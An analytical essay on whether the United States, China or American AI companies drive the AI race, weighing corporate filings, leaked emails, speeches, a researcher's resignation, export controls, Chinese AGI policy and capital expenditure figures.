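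The wording of the government's request for comments also encouraged this kind of answer, since anyone who wanted something from this government had a reason to use its terms. The White House (2025) invited comments under an executive order on "American Leadership in AI" and received more than 10,000. Just Security lists contributors as different as Google, a business lobby and an association of news publishers, and describes them all as advising on how to advance American technological leadership.

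Some of Lehane's claims were less alarming. He wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model was at best on a par with several American ones. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, he believed that the United States was winning on talent and chips, while China had made massive progress on energy. An opportunist might have painted a darker picture, so these concessions count slightly in his favour. But energy was one of the things OpenAI wanted the government's help with.

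His complaint about regulation fits the opportunist a little better. He cited 781 state AI bills, but these were only proposals. Sherwood News points out that the United States had barely restricted AI development, apart from requirements late in President Biden's term that Trump had already revoked. In another filing that October, OpenAI (2025) again linked the American lead to chips, data, talent and energy. The filing adds almost no new evidence, because the same company was making much the same case to the same office.

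Nvidia and Anthropic invoke the same race but draw opposite conclusions about export controls, and each conclusion suits the company's business. Nvidia, which sells chips, has called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which uses chips and competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls. Transformer reports both positions. We would expect this pattern if commercial interest shapes how companies describe the race, even if their executives believe what they say.

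### Emails about Google and a warning about China

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started a competing company, sued OpenAI in 2024. The case, *Musk v. OpenAI*, made private emails public. In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In December 2018, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they needed billions of dollars a year to stay relevant compared with Google and its subsidiary DeepMind.

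These emails are much better evidence than the 2025 filing because they predate the lawsuit by years, name a rival, and connect that rival to a decision. They suggest that OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google, which supports the view that American companies race one another. They don't show that Google was also reacting to OpenAI. For that, we would need similar emails from inside Google.

The private messages published in the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI are less decisive than the internal order in the invented example. Altman was writing to Musk, a rich man who already feared Google's lead in AI, so his message was partly a pitch. Both sides also chose what to publish. Musk wanted to show that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, and OpenAI wanted to show that Musk had agreed it needed far more money. But neither was trying to prove who drove the AI race, so their choices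 probably distort the evidence on that question less than on the questions they were fighting over.

In 2017, Altman reportedly named a different rival when he spoke to US intelligence officials. He warned them of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions from the government to keep up. When asked for his source, he said he had "heard things", according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the project. One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

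Several outlets have repeated this story, but they all rely on *The New Yorker*, so together they count as one source. The official's judgement is also narrower than Futurism's interpretation that Altman had made it all up. In 2017, China's government did publish a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Altman could have heard an exaggerated account of it.

Altman warned Musk about Google and warned intelligence officials about China, in each case naming the rival the listener was most likely to worry about. He may have feared both, but this pattern is more likely if he was choosing the rival to suit the listener. That makes OpenAI's later warnings about China somewhat less persuasive. His claim to the officials probably didn't speed up the race through government money, because OpenAI later raised its billions from private investors, including $13 billion from Microsoft.

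### Trump's claim that America started the race

On 23 July 2025 Donald Trump told an AI summit in Washington that America was "the country that started the AI race" and was going to win it. The White House posted the sentence on its website. To someone who thinks Washington drives the race and Beijing responds, this looks like an admission by the president.

A statement against interest is good evidence because people rarely make one unless it is true, but that reasoning fails if the speaker thinks he is boasting. The transcript in Roll Call's *Speech* (2025) opens with Trump welcoming "so many tech leaders and luminaries", and he promised the same audience to do "whatever it takes to lead the world". According to Fox News (2025), he also said that Biden "had a plan to lose the AI race". To this audience, saying that America started the race meant that Americans had invented the technology.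 A president would be about as likely to say that whether or not American policy had made China go faster.

Trump also said in the speech that "whether we like it or not" the country was suddenly in a fast-paced competition. An analyst could quote one sentence to show that the United States started the race and the other to show that it had no choice. We learn little from either sentence. Trump also did not witness how the companies' competition began, since he was describing other people's decisions.

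His promise to do whatever it takes is more useful, because we can check it against what the government does. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* traces his "beat China" theme largely to the industry, which had direct access to the White House through Trump's AI adviser, the investor David Sacks. Associated Press' *From tech podcasts to policy* (2025) likewise describes the plan Trump was launching as leaning heavily on Silicon Valley's ideas. If this is right, the President's speech and the companies' filings are not independent evidence of a race with China, because they partly repeat the same claim.

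### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". At Anthropic, he wrote, people understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quotes the posts.

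His resignation cost him money, because Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two more months, so the loss is evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right.

His testimony was also limited. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, by his own account. We should probably believe this, because it weakens his case. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes his prediction about what comes next, which anyone outside the company could have made: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

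Coxon is a better witness to what his colleagues said to each other about their reasons. If he described those reasons accurately, Anthropic moves fast because of what it expects its rivals to do, so in the terms used here, they are driving it. His testimony doesn't show that Anthropic drives its rivals, although headlines about a reckless company could easily leave that impression. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he thought the industry was sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that people used this fear to justify pushing ahead. This somewhat supports the view that the race is partly an excuse, but he named an American company alongside China.

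Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, thinks the exchange exposes a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone. Hubinger's statement was awkward for his employer, so it is good evidence that people at Anthropic believe AI is dangerous. But he confirmed only that part of Coxon's account. He didn't say that Anthropic was going faster because of a competitor, and the trap is Stanciuc's interpretation.

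### Conviction and salesmanship

The strongest argument for racing is in two essays from 2024, Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". Both writers expect very powerful AI soon and fear what an authoritarian state would do if it built it first. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted a trillion-dollar expansion of American computing and energy. Amodei proposed that a group of democracies build powerful AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Under his plan, authoritarian countries could then become democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a coalition with superior AI-enhanced weapons.

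This argument doesn't require China to be racing already. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Communist Party would wake up to AGI, and someone who sincerely expected this could want to move first. Evidence that Beijing has shown little interest in AGI may therefore weaken the claim that China drives the race without showing that its American advocates are insincere.

Coxon's posts contain the best evidence that at least part of the conviction is real. He wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press, but that he had heard the same people "express fear privately". An opportunist would be expected to sound more frightened in public than in private. But his remark is about the dangers of AI in general, so it doesn't show that anyone privately feared China.

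The case that the story is a sales argument rests mostly on who used it and when. In 2018, when the US Senate questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data, he warned that new restrictions could leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier, he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Transformer that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done in Washington.

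The timing of a company's warnings about China is better evidence than how often it mentions China. If the warnings appear when the company faces regulation or wants a contract, and stop when it wants access to the Chinese market, self-interest explains them better than belief does. Zuckerberg's case comes closest to this pattern. It is hard to know whether the other cases fit, because companies are always facing some regulation and seeking some contract.

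Shortly after his essay appeared, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Someone who believed the essay would make those investments, but so would someone who had written it to attract money, so the fund's likelihood ratio is close to 1. The fund does give him a financial interest in the build-out he recommends, so his later statements deserve more caution than the essay.

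A company can also believe its warnings about China and still use them to get what it wants. Fear of China drives the race only if it makes a company go faster than it otherwise would. The statements give little reason to think it does at OpenAI or Meta, whose warnings about China mostly accompany requests they had other reasons to make. The statements better support the idea that Anthropic goes faster because it believes a less responsible developer would otherwise build advanced AI first, but that developer could as easily be American as Chinese.

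### Whether a story can start a race

The story of a race with China would be self-fulfilling only if Americans believed it and sped up, and the Chinese then saw this and sped up too.

There is some evidence for the American half. According to the AI Now Institute, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s on a "Strategic Computing Initiative", partly because it was anxious about Japanese dominance in AI. The programme failed. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) traces how the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI spread. People in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought it into the mainstream. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has since recommended such a project, but its recommendation does not commit the government to one. Nobody knows how much less the American companies would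 have built without the story.

There is less evidence for the Chinese half. China's state broadcaster covered OpenAI's letter within three days of its submission (CGTN, 2025). American statements clearly reach China quickly, but this coverage doesn't show whether they change anything there. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for an AI conference when Trump's Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told her that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. The race story could plausibly work this way, weakening the cautious side of a Chinese debate without persuading anyone that AGI was near, but the evidence here is one person's remark to an American guest.

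Stronger evidence would come from Chinese decisions. If officials cited American speeches in internal papers as a reason to spend more on AGI, the story would have had an effect. Timing could also help, but American rhetoric and American models often advance together, so we would need a case in which one changed without the other. If Chinese developers sped up after a belligerent speech in a month with no important American release, that would point to the story. If they sped up only after important releases, however Americans were talking at the time, the technology would be the better explanation.

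The story could also speed up American companies directly. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of AGI makes it look inevitable that some company will build it, even if others don't. A manager who believes this sees no point in holding back. Internal messages could show whether managers reason this way, but Coxon's account of Anthropic suggests that at least some do.

### The accusers' interests

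People who blame others for the race have interests of their own, so their statements need the same tests. Chinese state media would say that Washington drives the race whether or not it does, so the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence either way. Musk was running a competitor to OpenAI when he accused it in court.

Transformer's case against the industry is more detailed, and its author discloses several interests. The publication's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. It also funded two of the research institutions that Transformer says shaped Biden's policy of containing China. The article therefore partly criticizes its own funder's influence, which makes it somewhat more credible. But one of the people behind the research, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had already made a similar argument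 with Kristy Loke in 2025, so the two articles are not independent support for the same attribution.

The AI Now Institute has an interest in a different conclusion. Its researchers oppose the concentration of power in a few technology companies, and they say that both excitement about AGI and fear of it help those companies. They may be right about the effect. If they also mean that people voice the fear in order to help the companies, that fits poorly with Hubinger's reply and Coxon's lost shares, since both men damaged a company that the fear was supposed to help.

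Critics suspect Coxon too, calling his resignation part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the biggest companies. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he decided to leave by himself and then took advice from people in AI safety, who quickly spread his message. Some of their organisations receive money from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and worries about dangerous AI. Coordination could explain why so many people read his posts, but it would not make them less accurate. His remaining OpenAI shares are a more direct interest. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that in November he called them "blood money", kept them, and then promised after public ridicule to give their value to AI safety organisations. While he held them, he called for OpenAI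 to slow down, which would probably have reduced their value.

Anthropic has also made accusations, with Amodei describing DeepSeek as "beholden to an authoritarian government". A draft AI bill that leaked from the company in 2026 would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was not clearly better than having no bill. In 2025, OpenAI had asked for similar relief from state laws, citing China as the reason.

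## What the sequence of American and Chinese government acts shows

A government that restricts exports or adopts a five-year plan commits itself further than an executive who gives a speech. Its acts also have dates, so we can put them in order. As with Cold War weapons, the order alone does little to prove that one act was a response to another. The evidence is better if officials recorded at the time that they were responding, or if they took a step they would otherwise have had little reason to take.

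### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) lists its targets: catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. These are relative goals in Huntington's sense, so Chinese planners were measuring China's progress against that of other countries.

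It is harder to say what prompted the plan. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of Go, a game that originated in China. That October the Obama White House published a strategy for AI research. Either event could have alarmed the Chinese government, but it also wanted new sources of economic growth, and we can't tell from the timing how much each reason mattered.

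The American response to the plan is better documented. The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the later export controls to a few officials, one of whom had worked for the commission. This is fairly good evidence that Chinese ambitions influenced American policy. But the policy began earlier, under the first Trump administration, which stopped the Chinese company Huawei from using Taiwan's leading chipmaker and kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

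In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, citing national security. Transformer and JPMorganChase say that officials also feared China would reach AGI first and gain a lasting advantage. But Transformer adds that senior officials became much more worried about AGI after ChatGPT was released, a month after the controls. Fear of AGI therefore explains the later tightening better than it explains the original decision.

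Washington tightened its chip restrictions in 2023 to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through affiliates abroad, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Washington was reacting to what Chinese companies were doing, which explains the change without any new act by Beijing.

In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, used the Chinese term for AGI for the first time. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between an imaginary believer and sceptic about China's aims, treats this as a sign of the leadership's interest. The meeting took place about half a year after the chip controls and a few months after ChatGPT appeared. If the controls had prompted the remark, we would expect it to be about chips. It used a term that everybody was using because of ChatGPT, which suggests that ChatGPT prompted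 it. ChatGPT was a common cause of new interest in both countries.

### Two plans in the summer of 2025

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, later said that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke it. R1 can't have caused a decision made on the day it came out, so the administration was only using it as a new argument for that decision.

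Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It declared a race for "global dominance" and called for less regulation, more data centres and wide use of American technology abroad. Several of his advisers didn't expect AGI soon, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Two administrations in a row said they were racing China, but they had different goals.

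China's "AI+" initiative aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services. ChinaTalk notes that it appeared in the Chinese government's annual work report in 2024, before Trump returned to office. The State Council published a detailed document on the initiative in August 2025, about a month after the American Action Plan. The plan could have affected the wording of that document, but it can't have been the source of the initiative.

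The acts of the following winter are more informative, because American pressure eased. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. By the end of May 2026 it had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Beijing nevertheless limited imports of the H200 to protect its own chipmakers, Brookings reports. If the Chinese chip programme simply tracked American pressure, it should have eased too. By then the programme didn't need a new American restriction to continue, although fear of another probably helped.

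China's five-year plan of March 2026 contains the most direct link between an American act and a Chinese one. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the export controls, particularly in semiconductors.

### How the starting date chooses the culprit

An account of these events can make either government look like the one that began it.

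| If the account begins with | Who seems to have begun | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2014 plan to lead the world in chips by 2030 | China | America's existing lead in chips |
| China's 2017 AI plan | China | AlphaGo and the Obama strategy |
| The first Trump administration's controls | United States | The Chinese plans of 2014 and 2017 |
| The October 2022 controls | United States | Everything above |
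| DeepSeek's release in January 2025 | China | Two years of controls that pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency |
| The Action Plan of July 2025 | United States | AI+ in the 2024 work report |

No row in this table is a neutral starting point. Choosing the earliest date doesn't solve the problem, because a country that is behind will usually have announced a plan to catch up, which the leading country didn't need to do. Starting in 2014 makes China the initiator largely because it was the weaker side, as Huntington's challengers usually were.

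All six rows also begin with governments or with a Chinese company, but the American companies could have alarmed both governments. OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020, and Transformer reports that policymakers were paying more attention to AI's rapid progress by 2021. A list of only government acts will always start with a government, so it can't be used to test the claim that the companies began the race.

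We can avoid some of this by asking about one step at a time. We can reasonably say that American controls made Beijing push harder for its own chips, whoever acted first, and that Chinese plans helped persuade Americans to adopt the controls. Neither claim establishes who began the sequence, and it isn't clear that anything could.

### The dialogue of September 2026 and the new chip rule

In late September 2026, after Xi visited the White House, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Anyone who read only the American text might conclude that Beijing had agreed to discuss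 superintelligence in Silicon Valley's sense of the word.

The agreement covers accidents and does not address the speed of AI development. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. Governments in a race have at least as much reason to want a warning channel as governments that are not, so the dialogue is almost no evidence about whether the United States and China are racing.

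Six days after Bessent spoke, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, because the department thinks the chips might end up in China.

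The department was reacting to Chinese companies that rented computing power abroad. They had been doing so for years, though, and the timing of the rule had a lot to do with American politics. The rule came after Republican losses in the midterm elections and during a scandal linking Nvidia's chief executive to a Singaporean company that American officials suspected of diverting chips to China. Because one department was preparing a restriction while another prepared a dialogue, it is hard to say who was racing whom, as with Allison's question about the Cold War.

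Beijing condemned the rule the next day and threatened countermeasures, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen two days later. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

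China could easily have retaliated on 24 November by letting its suspension of export controls on gallium and other minerals that chipmakers need expire, but it extended the suspension. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* quotes a researcher at the Commerce Ministry who said that China was showing some patience but might still act. The extension counts against the idea that each government automatically responds to the other. But withholding gallium would have hurt American chipmakers without speeding up Chinese AI, so the extension is little evidence of how hard Beijing is working on AI.

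### Whether export controls provoked Chinese effort or limited it

The controls seem to have both limited the computing power available to Chinese AI developers and provoked a larger effort to make chips.

The evidence for the first effect is strong. Although Chan thinks the United States relies on export controls too heavily, he told Congress that they had slowed Chinese AI development in the near term. After the November rule, Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that Chinese developers faced a "total lockdown" for now, because American companies were also making it harder to copy their models through distillation. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had estimated that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from data centres rented abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggling. If that is right, the new rule and stricter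 enforcement threaten about 40 per cent of that supply.

The evidence for provocation needs more care, because Chinese companies' share of China's AI chip market can rise even if they produce no more chips. Chan reports that they supplied 41 per cent of China's AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia alone had supplied 90 per cent or more before 2023. Suppose China had bought 90 Nvidia chips and 10 Chinese ones, and the controls then cut the Nvidia chips to 15. The Chinese share would rise to 40 per cent with no increase in Chinese production. Production figures are better evidence, and the ones Chan reports also suggest expansion. Huawei plans to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Chinese factories want to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within two years.

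Some of this would have happened anyway, because China had wanted to lead the world in chips since 2014. Chan argues that two waves of American controls, under the first Trump administration and Biden, put that effort into "high gear". His account is believable because the five-year plan supports it and because he doesn't oppose export controls altogether. Nvidia and Chinese state media also say that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, but they would say so even if it were false.

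Provoking a chip programme isn't the same as provoking a race to AGI, but more Chinese chips would eventually let Chinese developers train larger models. The controls could therefore speed up Chinese AI in the 2030s after slowing it in the 2020s. Chan thinks this is possible. The effect may also be hard to undo. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Alibaba is training the next version of its Qwen model on its own chips, and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. A company that has rewritten its software for Chinese chips has less reason to return to Nvidia if the controls are lifted.

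### The case that Beijing is racing to AGI

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, makes a detailed case that the Chinese government is pursuing AGI and that AGI has been part of its policy since the 2017 plan, which included research on theories and models of "general" AI. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a way to seize the initiative in global technological competition. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. The city's 2023 policy called for "exploring new paths" to AGI, including systems modelled on the brain, and Anhui and Shanghai also adopted AGI programmes. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's release, Xi told the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI.

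On this view, the sceptics are wrong to treat adoption and AGI as alternatives, because adoption brings in money, data and political support for frontier research. If that is right, we would expect even a government that wanted AGI to publish policy documents about putting AI in factories, and the absence of AGI from such a document is only weak evidence that the government doesn't want it.

Evidence from Chinese companies strengthens the case. DeepSeek's founder says the company's "destination is AGI", and Zhipu's founder has said Zhipu aims to lead the world in developing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive calls AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. State-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025.

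*Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a state-backed project in Wuhan that is pursuing AGI through "embodiment", in which AI agents learn by interacting with a real environment. The organisers plan to extend it nationwide. Several leading Chinese scientists believe AGI will need embodiment. If they are right, or if Beijing believes them, China could be pursuing AGI without building the huge data centres that Americans look for.

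### The case that it isn't

Sceptics first object that Jamestown translates the ambiguous Chinese term as AGI throughout. A few months after the Politburo used the term in 2023, the party newspaper *People's Daily* explained it as AI that can do many tasks instead of one. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) likewise says the Chinese term is about goals such as manufacturing productivity, while AGI in the American sense is about rivalling human cognition. This distinction is more persuasive because the commission had called for an American Manhattan Project for AGI.

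Most of Jamestown's examples still make sense if you replace "AGI" with "general-purpose AI". A competition in Inner Mongolia for applications of general-purpose AI, for example, is ordinary industrial policy. The exceptions are the Beijing institute and the city's search for new paths, since nobody needs brain-inspired research to reach the kind of general-purpose AI that ChatGPT already was. So at least some Chinese officials are paying for research on AGI in the strong sense. But those examples come from cities and research institutes, so they are weaker evidence of what Xi wants.

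The sceptics' second objection is about compute. ChinaTalk's sceptic points to a Chinese industry ministry funding programme that listed both AGI and the metaverse as focuses. Its projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 AI chips when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The believer replies that export controls left China without enough chips. But by one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. The chips went to many smaller data centres, some of which were underused. In 2026, Transformer still found no concerted government move to centralise compute.

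How much this absence tells us depends on the kind of AGI programme Beijing might be pursuing. Suppose the chance that chips would by now be pooled in giant clusters is 80 per cent if Beijing is pursuing AGI as American companies do, 20 per cent if it is relying on embodiment, and 10 per cent if it is not pursuing AGI at all. On these invented figures, the absence of such clusters favours "not at all" over the American approach by 4.5 to 1, but over embodiment by only 1.1 to 1. The sceptics therefore have a good argument that China is not copying the American effort, but only a weak one that it is not pursuing AGI by a different route.

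Secrecy does not convincingly explain the missing clusters. Much is publicly known about China's drive for chips, even though Chan compares it to the Manhattan Project. Reuters has even reported on China's prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, built in a Shenzhen laboratory. A small research group inside a military institute could stay hidden for years, but it would be unlikely to win the AI race.

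China's drive to make its own chips is weak evidence of interest in AGI, because a government that expected to be cut off from foreign chips would want its own for phones, cars, weapons and ordinary AI services. Beijing's limits on H200 imports are some evidence that it is not racing urgently toward AGI, because a government that expected AGI within a few years would want every good chip it could get.

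Several publications from 2026 support the sceptics, but they are not all independent. Chan told Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, and he also wrote the Brookings article and appears in the Transformer article. JPMorganChase similarly concludes that Beijing is betting on wide deployment. The main new evidence for the other side is the five-year plan, which says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The August 2025 document on AI+ did not mention AGI, so the plan is a step towards it. But exploring paths commits the government to little, and the term "general artificial intelligence" is still ambiguous.

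The evidence so far favours those who doubt that China's government is racing to AGI. There is much clearer evidence that Beijing wants to lead in AI more broadly, and that some Chinese companies want AGI. China's leaders could, however, change their minds faster than their published plans would show.

### What each side should expect to see

Jamestown expected the Chinese government to set more demanding targets for compute, model capability and the use of AI agents, and then to launch new national programmes. Targets for the use of agents would fit either view, so capability targets would be better evidence. ChinaTalk would change its verdict if the government or large investors radically concentrated their resources and changed how they spoke about AI in public.

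| | If Beijing is racing to AGI | If wide adoption is the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips | The state pools them in a few very large clusters | They stay spread among companies and provinces |
| Foreign chips | Beijing lets in as many as Washington will sell | Beijing limits imports to help its own chipmakers |
| State money | Much more goes to training frontier models | Most goes to factories, robots and services |
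| The best Chinese models | The state restricts access to them | Companies go on releasing them freely |

Embodied research would be the hardest to judge, because money for robots fits both columns. The useful sign would be whether the state pays for robots that do factory work or for experiments with no near-term commercial use.

Beijing has already given one signal that fits the left-hand column. By early December 2026 it had proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that are capable of hacking and trained on sensitive data. A government might do this because it saw its best models as strategic assets in a race, because it was worried about cyberattacks, or because it wanted something to bargain with after the American rule of 16 November. A wider ban on releasing the most capable Chinese models, including those that are not especially good at hacking, would be harder to explain without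 a race.

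## What investment shows

Publicly traded companies have to report what they spend, so their spending is easier to observe than their motives. People who argue about the AI race often infer from these reports that whoever spends most is leading, that a company whose spending grows fast must be racing, or that companies whose spending grows together must be reacting to one another. All three conclusions need evidence beyond the spending figures.

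### What the American companies spend

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on such assets between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026). Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* also tracks how much the four companies have told investors they will spend in all of 2026.

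| Company | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Google | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

The companies' early remarks about 2027 point to another increase, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of a trillion dollars is likely.

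Amazon spends the most, but few people would say it leads in frontier models. It builds most of its data centres for its cloud business, which rents computing power to others. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the table because they rent much of their compute from companies like these, so part of Amazon's and Microsoft's spending supports OpenAI's and Anthropic's work. OpenAI has also announced projects with partners. The best known is Stargate, a January 2025 plan to invest $500 billion over four years.

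Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is now spending on a similar scale. It has budgeted to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The 2027 budget is higher than any company's 2026 plan in the table, though actual spending may differ.

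All four companies in the table planned to spend more in July than in January. They could have been matching one another, but they also buy from many of the same suppliers, and higher chip prices would have raised all four budgets even if none of them added data centres. The October changes were small. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity, so the cut isn't evidence that it had become less worried about its rivals.

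### Comparing Chinese spending

JPMorganChase researchers estimate AI spending in 2025 at $490 billion for American firms and $98 billion for Chinese firms, a ratio of five to one. Two of the largest Chinese companies have since increased their spending sharply.

| Company | Capex, April–June 2026 | Capex, July–September 2026 | July–September compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 52.8bn yuan | 81.4bn yuan ($12.2bn) | up 527% |
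| Alibaba | 67.8bn yuan | 50.5bn yuan ($7.5bn) | up 60% |

The third-quarter figures are from *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). The two companies together spent less than a tenth as much as the four American companies. This comparison leaves out ByteDance, which is private, and Huawei.

Spending in a single quarter can be misleading. Alibaba's spending fell by about 25% between the two periods, and the company lists purchasing cycles among the reasons its figures fluctuate, according to Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Even so, it spent more than 118 billion yuan in six months, nearly a third of the 380 billion yuan in the three-year investment plan it announced in 2025.

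State spending is harder to count. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026) describes a new $138 billion national venture capital fund with AI for robots and other machines as a key target. Adding the fund to the companies' capex would be a mistake, because it also invests in other technologies and spreads its spending over several years. If the fund bought shares in an AI company that then bought chips, the same money would be in the total twice. Provinces and cities also pay for data centres.

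Prices also distort the comparison. Chan explains that Chinese factories have to make advanced chips with older machines, which yields fewer usable chips and makes each one more expensive. Buildings and electricity are probably cheaper in China. JPMorganChase puts the average price of electricity in late 2025 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour there and 18 cents in the United States, although electricity is a running cost, so it doesn't count as capex.

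An example shows how much this could matter. About 65 per cent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and 35 per cent on data centres. Suppose that a Chinese company pays twice as much as Google for equally powerful equipment and half as much for the buildings. To match one dollar of Google's spending, it needs:

$$0.65 \times 2 + 0.35 \times 0.5 \approx 1.48 \text{ dollars}$$

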